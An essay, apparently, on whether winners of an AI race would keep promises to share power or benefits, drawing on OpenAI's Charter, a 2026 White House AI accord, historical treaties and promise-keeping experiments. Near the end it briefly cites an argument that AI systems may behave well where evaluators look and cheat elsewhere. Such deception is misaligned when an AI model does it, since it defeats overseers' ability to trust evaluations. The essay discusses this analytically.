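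The trigger also works badly in a crowded race. Suppose three suitable projects each have a 30 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. None of them meets the condition, so OpenAI can keep racing against all three. But if their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.7^3$, or about 66 per cent. OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared a competitive race, but the clause becomes less likely to apply as the competitors become more evenly matched.

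OpenAI left the remaining specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Stopping might mean ending all training, or only giving up the largest models while continuing to sell products. Assisting might mean lending researchers and chips, or handing over OpenAI's own models. The other project would have to accept the terms, so OpenAI could make an offer it expected the project to refuse, then report that talks had failed. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors not to compete, could give OpenAI another reason to do nothing.

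Most of these gaps were understandable in 2018, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit that couldn't have known which projects would be close to AGI. They became harder to excuse as the race took shape, because OpenAI could then have filled them in.

### What OpenAI's 2026 principles leave out

On 26 April 2026 Altman published a new statement of OpenAI's principles. Desmarais compares it with the Charter and finds no mention of stepping aside to help another project. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to make sure that serious problems are solved before it goes further.

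An expectation is weaker than a commitment. If those periods never come, OpenAI will have made a bad forecast without breaking a promise. The new passage is broader than the old clause in that it doesn't require a rival to be ahead. It also implies that OpenAI might hold back its own work until it and others have solved a problem.

Altman doesn't mention the Charter, so he neither withdraws the old promise nor reaffirms it. OpenAI can cite the Charter if someone accuses it of abandoning the promise, and the principles if someone asks it to step aside. He reserves the right to update OpenAI's positions as it learns more and promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't explain why the old promise is missing.

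He may have had a good reason. Desmarais quotes a blog post from the same month in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. On this view, putting OpenAI's staff and chips behind the leading project would make things worse by helping that project towards a decisive strategic advantage. This is a strong objection to the clause, and if it was the reason, OpenAI could easily have said so.

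### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its wording shows how much room to escape a promise can leave, even when the signatories are still competing and an angry public is watching, though the document isn't strictly a pledge.

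The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four duties, which the accord calls layers of controls and audits. Each company should:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't hack into systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
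- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, judges the accord by the legal standard for CFIUS's agreements with companies, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord states that the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The negotiator writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had violated a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to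 meet regularly to establish standards.

This is slightly too harsh, because the accord also includes the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The companies did commit themselves, but to duties so loose that they could fulfill them without doing much. For example, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended, so weak controls would pass if they worked as designed.

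NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. None of the four duties requires a company to publish what the auditor finds. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

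The duty to prevent hacking is the easiest to check because victims may notice a hack. But the accord covers only hacking or access "in unintended ways", and the company knows best what it intended.

Press coverage made the promise sound firmer than it was. In the agency report *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), the document "mandates" the four layers and companies "are required to" act. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing robust internal controls". A vague promise can therefore earn a company much of the trust that a strict one would, while leaving it free to do less.

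### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to lead responsible AI policy at Google, argues that the FTC could act if a company ignored the accord. A public commitment tells the world what a company intends to do, so the FTC can treat it as a deception if the company doesn't follow through. Mehta calls this the primary enforcement mechanism he knows of.

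Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. He is also vice chair of a new government task force that is considering how existing liability laws could apply to these companies.

But to prove deception, the FTC would have to show what the company led its customers to believe, and that it was misleading. That would be fairly easy if a company claimed to have an outside auditor and had none, but much harder if it had controls and the dispute was over whether they were "robust". A firm public restatement such as Zuckerberg's may give the agency stronger evidence than the accord itself.

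Mehta's argument also applies better to the accord than to pledges about the world after transformative AI. The FTC protects consumers, so it would be of little use to a foreign government that never received its promised share of the future. The FTC is also part of the same government that chose self-policing over regulation, and Trump described the accord as only "morally binding". If that government won the race, it would be very unlikely to use the FTC to enforce its own promises.

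### When a government interprets its own promise

A government may reinterpret a treaty without changing its text. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to develop, test or deploy missile defences based in space. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to build such defences with lasers and other new technology, announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test them. Its lawyers relied on an attached statement in which the two sides had agreed to discuss limits on systems based on "other physical principles" if anyone created them.

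Many senators and most of the treaty's American negotiators rejected this reading. The administration said it would keep to the stricter interpretation in practice for the time being, Congress restricted money for tests that would violate it, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. The promise survived because Congress could withhold money from the executive. The government discovered the gap when a new technology made the promise inconvenient, and a winner of the AI race would start looking for gaps in its own promises at the same point.

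The definitions that AI promises depend on are just as easy to change. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order also calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. If a government promised to share the benefits of "super intelligence", a later president could narrow the definition and owe less without changing the promise.

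### The case for vagueness

Vague wording lets parties agree when they couldn't agree on details. Six fierce competitors signed the accord at a single meeting, while Amodei said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If the companies had insisted on choosing auditors and penalties first, they probably wouldn't have had an accord to sign.

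Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves questions open. But not everyone accepted the vague terms. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign.

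A promise that nobody can enforce may also reveal more about its maker than a binding one does. In *Reputation and Discretion in Financial Contracting* (1993), Arnoud Boot, Stuart Greenbaum and Anjan Thakor asked why financial firms make promises that they can legally break. A firm builds a reputation for reliability by honouring a promise it could have escaped, whereas honouring a binding guarantee shows only that it obeys the courts. In a crisis, the firm can break an unenforceable promise, giving up some of that reputation to save money. Likewise, an AI company that interprets its own vague promises generously would give better evidence of good faith than one that obeys a court order.

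Reputation can hold a firm to a vague promise only if outsiders can tell whether the firm is being generous or stingy, which is difficult when it publishes little. The firm must also expect to need its reputation again. A bank abandons such a promise when paying would ruin it, but the winner of the AI race might do so when it was richer than ever and no longer needed anyone's trust.

Promisers also need room for surprises. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) describes a government that hands control of inflation to a central banker who dislikes it more than the government does, but keeps the right to overrule him if it accepts a penalty. In normal times overruling him isn't worth the penalty. After an extreme shock it would be, so the central banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. This makes the government's promise credible in ordinary circumstances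 while leaving it flexibility in emergencies.

Everyone knows that Lohmann's escape clause exists, and using it carries a penalty. A vague promise lets its maker escape without a penalty, and outsiders may not notice. The need for flexibility is therefore a reason to write down the exceptions and attach a penalty to using them. The penalty must be larger than the ordinary temptation to break the promise and smaller than the harm of honoring it in a real emergency. In the two-power example, the winner gains 5,000 by keeping everything, so a penalty of 100 units would not deter it.

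### A clause that outsiders could check

OpenAI's promise to stop competing could have read something like this:

> A panel of five assessors, of whom OpenAI appoints one, will publish every six months its estimate of each listed developer's chance of building a system that passes the attached tests within two years. If the panel finds that another developer meets the attached safety standards, and gives it a chance that is at least 50 per cent and higher than OpenAI's, OpenAI will within 30 days stop all training runs above the attached size limit and offer that developer a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for two years. Any listed developer, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, may demand that OpenAI comply. OpenAI may change this clause only with the panel's consent and a year's notice.

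The panel would now judge the trigger, and the 30 days would start when it published its estimate. By the end of them, OpenAI would either have stopped and made the offer or not. Evaluators with enough access to the company could check whether the large training runs had ended.

The redraft would still have weaknesses. A better training method might let OpenAI build an equally powerful model while staying under the size limit, and AI systems may pass the attached tests without having the abilities the drafters had in mind. The panel would need confidential information from rivals, who might refuse to share it. The crowded race would remain a problem unless a second trigger covered the chance that at least one developer would succeed. The panel could update the attachments, but the more it could change, the more OpenAI would gain by influencing who sat on it.

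OpenAI would also have to agree to all this, and companies tend to accept strict terms only while the event that triggers them seems remote. If OpenAI did agree, the leading rival would press it to comply. But nobody would be strong enough to press a winner, so careful drafting could make a winner's refusal to hand over 5,000 units obvious to everyone without giving anyone the means to collect them.

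## What did earlier holders of sudden power do with their promises?

In 1943 the United States promised to work with Britain on the atomic bomb, which neither country had yet. By the end of 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it had stopped sharing the technology. This may be the closest historical match to a winner of the AI race breaking its promise. The 1943 promise was secret and the leaders who made it were no longer in office, so greed wasn't the only cause.

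### Sharing the atomic bomb

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) on 19 August 1943. They promised that their countries would never use atomic weapons against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. The Americans were paying for most of the plants, so Britain let the president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work and settle disputes about the agreement's meaning.

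The stated purpose of this collaboration was to finish the bomb quickly. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, he and Churchill recorded a promise that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it.

In November 1945 Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, who had succeeded Roosevelt and Churchill, signed a short memorandum with the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Within six months they disagreed about what this meant. The State Department's adviser on atomic energy later described the dispute (Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*). Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own projects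 during the war and was entitled to the results of the joint one. Truman replied that the promised cooperation covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him when he signed that it meant more.

Truman's reading had some basis, since the Quebec Agreement required "full and effective interchange" in research but left the design and operation of large plants to case-by-case arrangements. But Arneson reports that an American draft of a new agreement would have covered the information each country needed for its own atomic programme, which is close to what Attlee was asking for. King had also signed the memorandum and might have settled the disagreement. According to U.S. State Department (1946) papers, Attlee urged him to take a strong position and he declined.

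Congress then ended most of the remaining cooperation. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. *Quebec Agreement*, an encyclopedia article, reports that British scientists still working in America lost access to papers they had written days earlier, and that the congressional committee on atomic energy didn't learn of the 1943 agreement until 12 May 1947. Churchill later said McMahon had told him there would have been no act if the senators had seen the agreement. The executive branch also had trouble with its own records, because somebody had misfiled Roosevelt's copy of the Hyde Park promise.

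Britain had been just as secretive. According to Hansard (1954), the record of debates in Parliament, former minister Herbert Morrison told Churchill that the Cabinet Office had confirmed that the War Cabinet was never informed of the agreement. Churchill answered that he had sent a telegram, but that the news might have "slipped out at some point" because people treated the project's code name with great respect.

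Secrecy explains much about the McMahon Act, because Congress didn't know about the promise. It doesn't explain Truman's refusal, which came in April 1946, months before the act. When members of Congress learned of the agreement, they were furious that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb and pressed Truman to remove the veto. American officials refused partly because they worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and about upsetting UN talks on international control of atomic energy. Bad faith is therefore too simple a charge, but the promise was ambiguous, and the United States, which no longer needed British scientists, chose the interpretation that was least burdensome to itself.

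The United States kept its promises longer when they required little sacrifice. It obtained British consent before bombing Hiroshima and never threatened Britain with atomic weapons.

Britain still had uranium, which the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies of ore equally. British stocks grew far beyond what Britain could use, while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the United States reopened negotiations, partly to get the British stockpile. The resulting arrangement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended whatever remained of the British veto. The United States got most of the ore, and Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson concedes that in practice the United States shared less than Britain would have liked. Britain did better than the loser in the two-power example,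 who has nothing to withhold, but it gave up a say over the use of the most powerful weapon in the world for fairly little.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 Britain and the United States signed a new agreement to exchange nuclear technology. Britain's success gave the Americans a reason to treat it as a partner again, though the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also alarmed Washington and made it want stronger allies. Cooperation resumed twelve years after the McMahon Act had ended it, by which time Britain had largely replaced what it had lost.

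### Disarming after a civil war

When a civil war ends in a settlement, the government and the rebels usually have to merge their forces into one army, so each side must give up the weapons it would need to enforce the agreement. Countries that make peace with each other keep their own armies, which may be why they negotiate an end to their wars much more often. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) found that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars.

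Walter examined 41 civil wars. She counted a settlement as successful if it lasted at least five years, and checked whether an outside power promised to protect the two sides while they carried out the terms. These guarantees ranged from a leader's public promise to the deployment of more than 10,000 soldiers. The table combines her list of wars with her results.

| Civil wars ending 1940–90 | Lasting settlement | Fought to a victory |
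|---|---|---|
| Serious negotiations and an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Serious negotiations, no guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious negotiations | 0 | 24 |

She mainly compares six successes in six wars with a guarantee to two in 35 without one. The middle row is a fairer benchmark because it excludes the 24 wars in which the two sides never seriously bargained and so had no promises to keep. Even there, only two of eleven negotiations without a guarantee succeeded. In both cases, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, the two sides fought mainly through armed peasants or hired tribes and had no partisan armies of their own to disband.

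The leaders who negotiated these settlements understood the problem. During talks on Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather the rebels controlled the army and his opponent held every seat in parliament than the reverse. He signed only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers in the country until a new government took over.

Six guaranteed settlements are a small sample, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that look likely to hold. Some of the successes also look less impressive over a longer period. Walter counts Lebanon as settled in 1976, when Syria sent in 30,000 troops, but most historians date the end of that war to 1990. In Sudan the guarantee was a personal promise made in 1972 by the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, whom officers overthrew two years later. In 1983 Sudan's president broke up the self-governing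 southern region that the settlement had created, and the war resumed. Five years is a reasonable test for a ceasefire but a very short one for a promise meant to last for centuries.

Walter's later book *Committing to Peace* extends the data to 1992 and again finds that civil wars rarely end by agreement without active outside help. Two cases from the 1990s are harder to reconcile with that finding. In Rwanda, the United Nations sent about 2,500 soldiers to help carry out a settlement signed in 1993, five times Walter's threshold for a moderate guarantee. When the genocide began the next April, the Security Council withdrew most of them. El Salvador's war ended in 1992 with only UN observers and police on the ground, and hasn't resumed. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* uses the region to question whether forceful guarantees are necessary.

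Virginia Page Fortna found that peace after a war tends to last longer where there are peacekeepers, according to the literature review *Mediated War and Civil War*. The same review describes Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie's finding that peace may also last longer when the two sides carry out agreements to share political, military, territorial and economic power. Walter had similarly noticed that a weak guarantee was enough where a settlement left each side with real strength of its own. In Sudan, for example, officers and soldiers from north and south each filled half the army's southern command. Where the political terms were vague, as in Lebanon, the guarantee took thousands of foreign troops.

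This work supports a weaker claim than Walter's original one. Outside guarantees help, but they aren't always necessary, and they fail if the guarantor loses interest. A government could guarantee promises between AI companies, but only while it stayed stronger than all of them.

### Lending money to a king

Seventeenth-century English kings were bad debtors. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 from London lenders for one year. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but made the lenders renew it. They got their money back in 1628, three years after his death. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt. Kings were most tempted to default during wars.

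In 1688 Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary on new terms. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that these terms made the government's promises credible. The king could no longer raise taxes, change the terms of a loan or dismiss judges on his own. The wealthy people who lent to the government had representatives in Parliament, which could block a default. Parliament in turn gave the king enough tax revenue that he had less need to break his promises. He also knew he could be removed if he broke them, because Parliament had removed two kings in forty years.

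The figures below come from North and Weingast. The interest rates are for selected long-term loans in or near the year shown.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new long-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | – |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 14% and 8% (1694) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1710 | £21.4 million | 6.25% (1707) |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

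Debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent in nine years. A borrower who wants much more money normally has to pay a higher interest rate, so falling rates suggest that lenders thought the risk had dropped.

Sussman and Yafeh's *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* (2006) disputes that Britain's reforms of 1688 soon lowered its interest rates. Rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, partly because of wars, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reforms in the short run.

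Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argues that lenders who distrust a king mostly refuse to lend, because a higher rate would only give him more reason to default. The English government had no long-term funded debt before 1693, so there was no earlier rate to compare. The cost of its long-term loans then fell from about 13.5 per cent in 1694 to 8.5 per cent in 1699, while short-term rates fell only from about 10 per cent to between 7 and 9. This seems a good defence of the claim that the Revolution changed something important, though it relies more on how much people lent than on what they charged.

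Cox also thinks North and Weingast picked the wrong reforms. Parliament couldn't really veto a default, because either side could cause one by refusing new taxes when the money ran out. Its strength came from keeping the king short of money. James II had received most of his revenue for life. Parliament gave William his customs revenue for six months, then another six, then a year, and later for four and five years. Cox estimates that the revenue Parliament could cut off was about 7 per cent of James's annual income and 69 per cent of William's.

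Who controlled Parliament also mattered. *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) shows that interest rates on the debt varied with the party in power. Most members were landowners, who would have paid lower taxes if the government had defaulted. Lenders were safe when they belonged to the Whig party's coalition, whose landowning members voted with them in return for support on religion and foreign policy. In France in 1715, somebody proposed limiting the king's power so that the royal debt would be easier to repudiate. Dividing power protects a promise only if those who receive a veto want the promise kept. A legislature with a veto might be no more willing than voters to protect an AI pledge made to foreigners.

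William needed Parliament's money because he was fighting France. Earlier kings had looked for ways to do without Parliament's money, and in the 1630s new customs duties almost let Charles I govern without calling Parliament. North and Weingast add that if England had had a standing army, the king would have controlled it, and the country might have gone the way of France and Spain. Unlike the English kings, a winner of the AI race could have both an income from its own AI systems and a security force that didn't depend on anyone else's consent.

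### How well do these cases fit the AI race?

The losers in these cases had time to respond. Britain took nearly six years to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, and England took most of a century, including a civil war, to bring its kings under control. An AI winner might move much faster. If its capabilities doubled every year and a rival needed six years to reach the winner's present level, the winner would by then be 64 times as capable as the rival. This gap wouldn't matter much if AI worked like nuclear weapons, where a country with a few bombs can deter one with thousands. But if more capability keeps bringing more power, reaching the winner's old level may help the rival very little.

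The winners in these cases also did not stop the losers from recovering. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and the United States never tried to prevent Britain from following. A winner of the AI race with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent rivals from catching up, and might think it safer to do so. The historical cases are therefore better evidence about a party with a large but temporary lead. They suggest that such a leader will reinterpret the burdensome parts of its promises, keep the easy ones, and become more generous when the other side regains something the leader wants.

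The choice of cases may also mislead. Economists study England after 1688 because its government became an exceptionally reliable borrower, and North and Weingast acknowledge that their account favours the winners' version of events. Walter's list includes only wars that killed at least a thousand people a year, so it leaves out conflicts that a believable promise prevented. The English case may therefore make promises look too reliable, while Walter's list may make them look too unreliable. People also remember the rare leaders who gave up power from conviction, and probably forget many who quietly kept it.

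Cases in which the weaker party never recovered are easy to overlook. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux and promised that no one could take the land without the consent of three-quarters of the adult men. After prospectors found gold there, Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of about a tenth of the men. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back.

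## Is it enough that the winner means what it says?

Nobody could have forced Congress to keep its promise about the Black Hills in 1877, but a Congress that cared about its word would have kept it anyway. Some people who work on AI safety hope the winner of the AI race will need no enforcement because it will want to do what it promised.

### The case for trusting good motives

Suppose a small group gains AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building something dangerous. On this view, the group should use that power to end the danger and then leave humanity's future to shared deliberation.

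The hope rests partly on who is likely to reach that position. Keeping control of such powerful AI would take unusual care and a willingness to admit mistakes, and people with those qualities may also see why they shouldn't settle moral questions for everyone forever. Most people, on reflection, probably wouldn't want to permanently fix even their own present values.

Enforcement also has drawbacks. A careful developer that spends a year negotiating inspections and penalties may lose the race to one that doesn't. And a body that could overrule the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would have to be stronger than the holder. Nobody could then enforce that body's own promises, and a few determined people might take it over. Enforcement can move the final power from a company to a government or an international agency, but the motives of whoever holds it will still matter.

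This last point seems right. The others are shakier, because careful engineering doesn't imply willingness to give up power, and a ruthless government could hire careful engineers or steal their work. Wanting one's values to improve also doesn't mean wanting to share power. A winner could spend centuries reflecting with its own advisers and revising its opinions without ever giving anyone else a say. A compassionate winner would even have a reason to break its promise that a greedy one wouldn't. If it could end most suffering tomorrow by imposing its own idea of a good world, keeping a promise to wait would mean letting the suffering go on.

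### Promises that nobody enforces

Economists have tested whether people keep their word when nobody can punish them. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) anonymously paired students as investor and partner. The investor could end the game with $5 for each of them or trust the partner. A trusted partner could keep $14 and leave the investor nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the investor $12 five times out of six. Because the roll sometimes failed, an investor who got nothing couldn't be sure that the partner had kept the $14.

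Forty-four per cent of partners shared when they couldn't communicate, and 67 per cent did when they could first send the investor a note. In a second version, which paid both players $7 if the investor ended the game, the figures were 25 and 49 per cent.

Two later experiments used the same kind of choice. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, let 192 students in Germany exchange messages before they knew which of them would decide. Ederer and Schneider (2022), in *Trust and Promises over Time*, tripled the amounts and tested 707 students in Zurich and at Yale. The table compares people who promised to share with people who could have promised but didn't.

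| Experiment | Cost of sharing | Shared after promising | Shared without promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg, both versions | $4 | 79% | 33% |
| Vanberg | €4 | 73% | 52% |
| Ederer and Schneider | $12 | 62% | 42% |

Some of the difference must arise because people who already meant to share had more reason to promise. But letting people send messages raised the overall rate in each experiment, so the promises probably changed what some of them did. The students don't seem to have been trying to impress the researchers. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the first experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove any worry about what an outside observer might think, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original.

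Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people keep promises because they feel guilty about disappointing others. Let $\tau$ be how likely the partner thinks the investor believes sharing to be, and $\gamma$ how strongly the partner feels guilt. An investor expects $10\tau$ on average, so a partner who keeps everything feels a loss of $10\gamma\tau$, and shares only if

$$14-10\gamma\tau<10, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma\tau>0.4.$$

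A partner with $\gamma=0.5$ would share if the investor seemed more than 80 per cent sure that the partner would, and otherwise wouldn't. If winners felt guilt only in this way, distrust would be self-fulfilling, because a winner that knew its rivals expected nothing would feel no guilt about giving them nothing.

Vanberg's experiment makes this less worrying. After the students had exchanged messages, he gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what another student had promised the new partner, who didn't know about it. They thought their new partners expected about as much as the old ones. Yet 73 per cent of deciders kept a promise they had made themselves, while only 54 per cent shared with someone who had received the promise from another student, hardly more than the 52 per cent who shared with a new partner who had received no promise.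 So people seem to feel bound by their own promises, whatever the other side expects, but hardly bound by anyone else's.

Pledges fall due long after people make them, and Ederer and Schneider tested whether promises weaken over time. Partners decided whether to share either immediately, within a day of leaving the laboratory, or three weeks later from outside it. With messages, the sharing rate was between 54 and 57 per cent in all three groups, compared with 35 to 38 per cent without them. Each partner made ten choices, one of which counted, so someone who had written "I will share" could share in only a few and claim to have kept the promise. But people who promised were, if anything, less likely to split their choices. They also remembered their promises well.

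These results are encouraging about ordinary decency, but a pledge about transformative AI would have to hold for much longer than three weeks and against a temptation much larger than $12. Even for four dollars or euros, about a quarter of the promisers in the first two experiments broke their word. In Ederer and Schneider's experiment, 42 per cent of all partners, counting those who couldn't send messages, shared in none of their ten choices.

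### Billionaires who promised to give

People seem to be worse at keeping promises to give later. Ederer and Schneider cite a study in which almost everyone who pledged to donate blood did not, and another in which people who told a Danish refugee charity they would give later often didn't.

The Giving Pledge is the nearest thing to a large test of whether the very rich keep such promises. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010 to persuade billionaires to promise more than half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is a moral commitment, not a contract. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have signed it.

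In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research group in Washington, found that eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had given away at least half of their wealth. Of the living people who signed in 2010, it judged that only one couple, John and Laura Arnold, had already done so. Those who were still billionaires had more than doubled their combined wealth since signing, even after inflation.

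The living signatories haven't broken their promise, because they can still keep it in their wills, and outsiders can't see every gift they make. Some may be giving sincerely and still falling behind. Someone whose fortune grows by 8 per cent a year and who gives away 5 per cent of it every year will be about two-thirds richer after 20 years. A winner whose wealth grows much faster than that could give enormous sums and still move further from a promise to share half.

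The duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney gave away almost all of his fortune, about $8 billion, before he died in 2023. But he had moved nearly all of his wealth to a foundation in 1984, more than 25 years before he signed the pledge.

### The general who went home

George Washington is the usual example of a leader who gave up power because he believed he should. In December 1776, with the American army close to defeat, Congress gave him sweeping powers for six months. He replied that the sword ought to be the first thing laid aside once the country's liberties were safe. In December 1783, after the war, he returned his commission to Congress and went home to his farm.

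Congress could hardly have made him do it. It didn't have the money to pay its army, and that March some officers had talked of using the army to threaten Congress until Washington persuaded them to stop.

But he had less to give up than the winner of an AI race would. By December most of his soldiers had gone home, and the thirteen states had their own militias. If he had tried to rule by force, he might well have failed and lost the reputation he cared about so much. His conduct is good evidence that some promises to give up power are sincere, but it doesn't show how he would have behaved if nobody could resist him.

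### How much trust does a rival need?

A rival doesn't have to be certain that a promise is sincere to trust it. The confidence it needs depends on what it would get by refusing.

Suppose one power in the two-power example offers the other half of everything if it stops racing. The rival cares about orders of magnitude, so it measures each outcome by the base-10 logarithm of its resources. Winning 10,000 units scores 4 and ending up with one unit scores 0. If it races with an even chance of winning, it can expect a score of 2. If it stops and the winner keeps the promise, it gets 5,000 units, which scores about 3.7. If the winner breaks the promise, it scores 0. Let $q$ be the chance that the winner keeps the promise. The rival should stop only if

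$$3.7\,q \ge 2,$$

which means it must be at least 54 per cent confident. Changing the size of the promised share gives different thresholds.

| Units promised to the rival | Confidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 54% |
| 9,000 | 51% |

Raising the offer from 5,000 to 9,000 lowers the threshold by only about three percentage points. A contender that has already promised half would therefore gain more by becoming easier to trust than by promising more.

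The threshold depends on the other assumptions. A rival that thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of winning needs 22 per cent confidence in the promise, and one that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance needs 87 per cent. If racing carries a one-in-five risk of a disaster that leaves both sides with one unit, and stopping avoids it, a rival with otherwise even odds of winning needs 43 per cent. A rival that values every unit equally won't stop at all, because racing would bring it 5,000.5 units on average and a perfectly reliable promise only 5,000.

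A rival's confidence that the promise will be kept has to reach 54 per cent after allowing for everything that could go wrong before it falls due. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent sure that the other side's leaders are sincere, 80 per cent sure that they or people like them will still be in charge, and 75 per cent sure that those people will still want to share after winning. Multiplying these gives 54 per cent, so a rival that was fairly optimistic on every point would still be undecided.

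### Sincerity that nobody can see

A dishonest contender can make the same promise as an honest one. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book warning against superintelligence, compares this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car is more than 80 per cent likely to work, and the seller's assurances don't help, because dishonest sellers give them too. The page is about promises made by AI systems, but the problem is the same when people make them. The page also describes a seller who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. A contender might likewise behave perfectly where outside evaluators can look and cheat where they can't.

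An honest contender would like to show that it is different from dishonest ones, but Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, gives a reason to think that it may be unable to. In one example, a borrower promises to repay a loan with interest, and a court takes her collateral if she doesn't. Borrowers with more collateral have more to lose by defaulting, but only they know how much they have.

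If lenders could see the collateral, they would lend more to borrowers who had plenty of it. When they can't, a borrower with little collateral can ask for the same large loan and then default. Lenders might respond by giving everyone a medium-sized loan at a rate that allows for some defaults. Suppose four borrowers in five will repay, and lenders advance 0.2 units at 50 per cent interest. A borrower who means to repay would prefer a slightly smaller loan at a little under 20 per cent. One who means to default would not, because she doesn't care about interest she will never pay. Anyone who asks for the cheaper loan must therefore intend to repay, so lenders can safely offer it. Once the honest borrowers switch to it, only those who mean to default still want the original loan, and lenders can no longer offer it without losing money.

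Li shows that under this reasoning, every borrower gets the terms that the least reliable one would get, no matter how rare unreliable borrowers are. If the poorest borrower has collateral of 0.1, even a borrower with ample collateral earns about 0.083 from her project, instead of the 0.25 she could earn if lenders could see her collateral.

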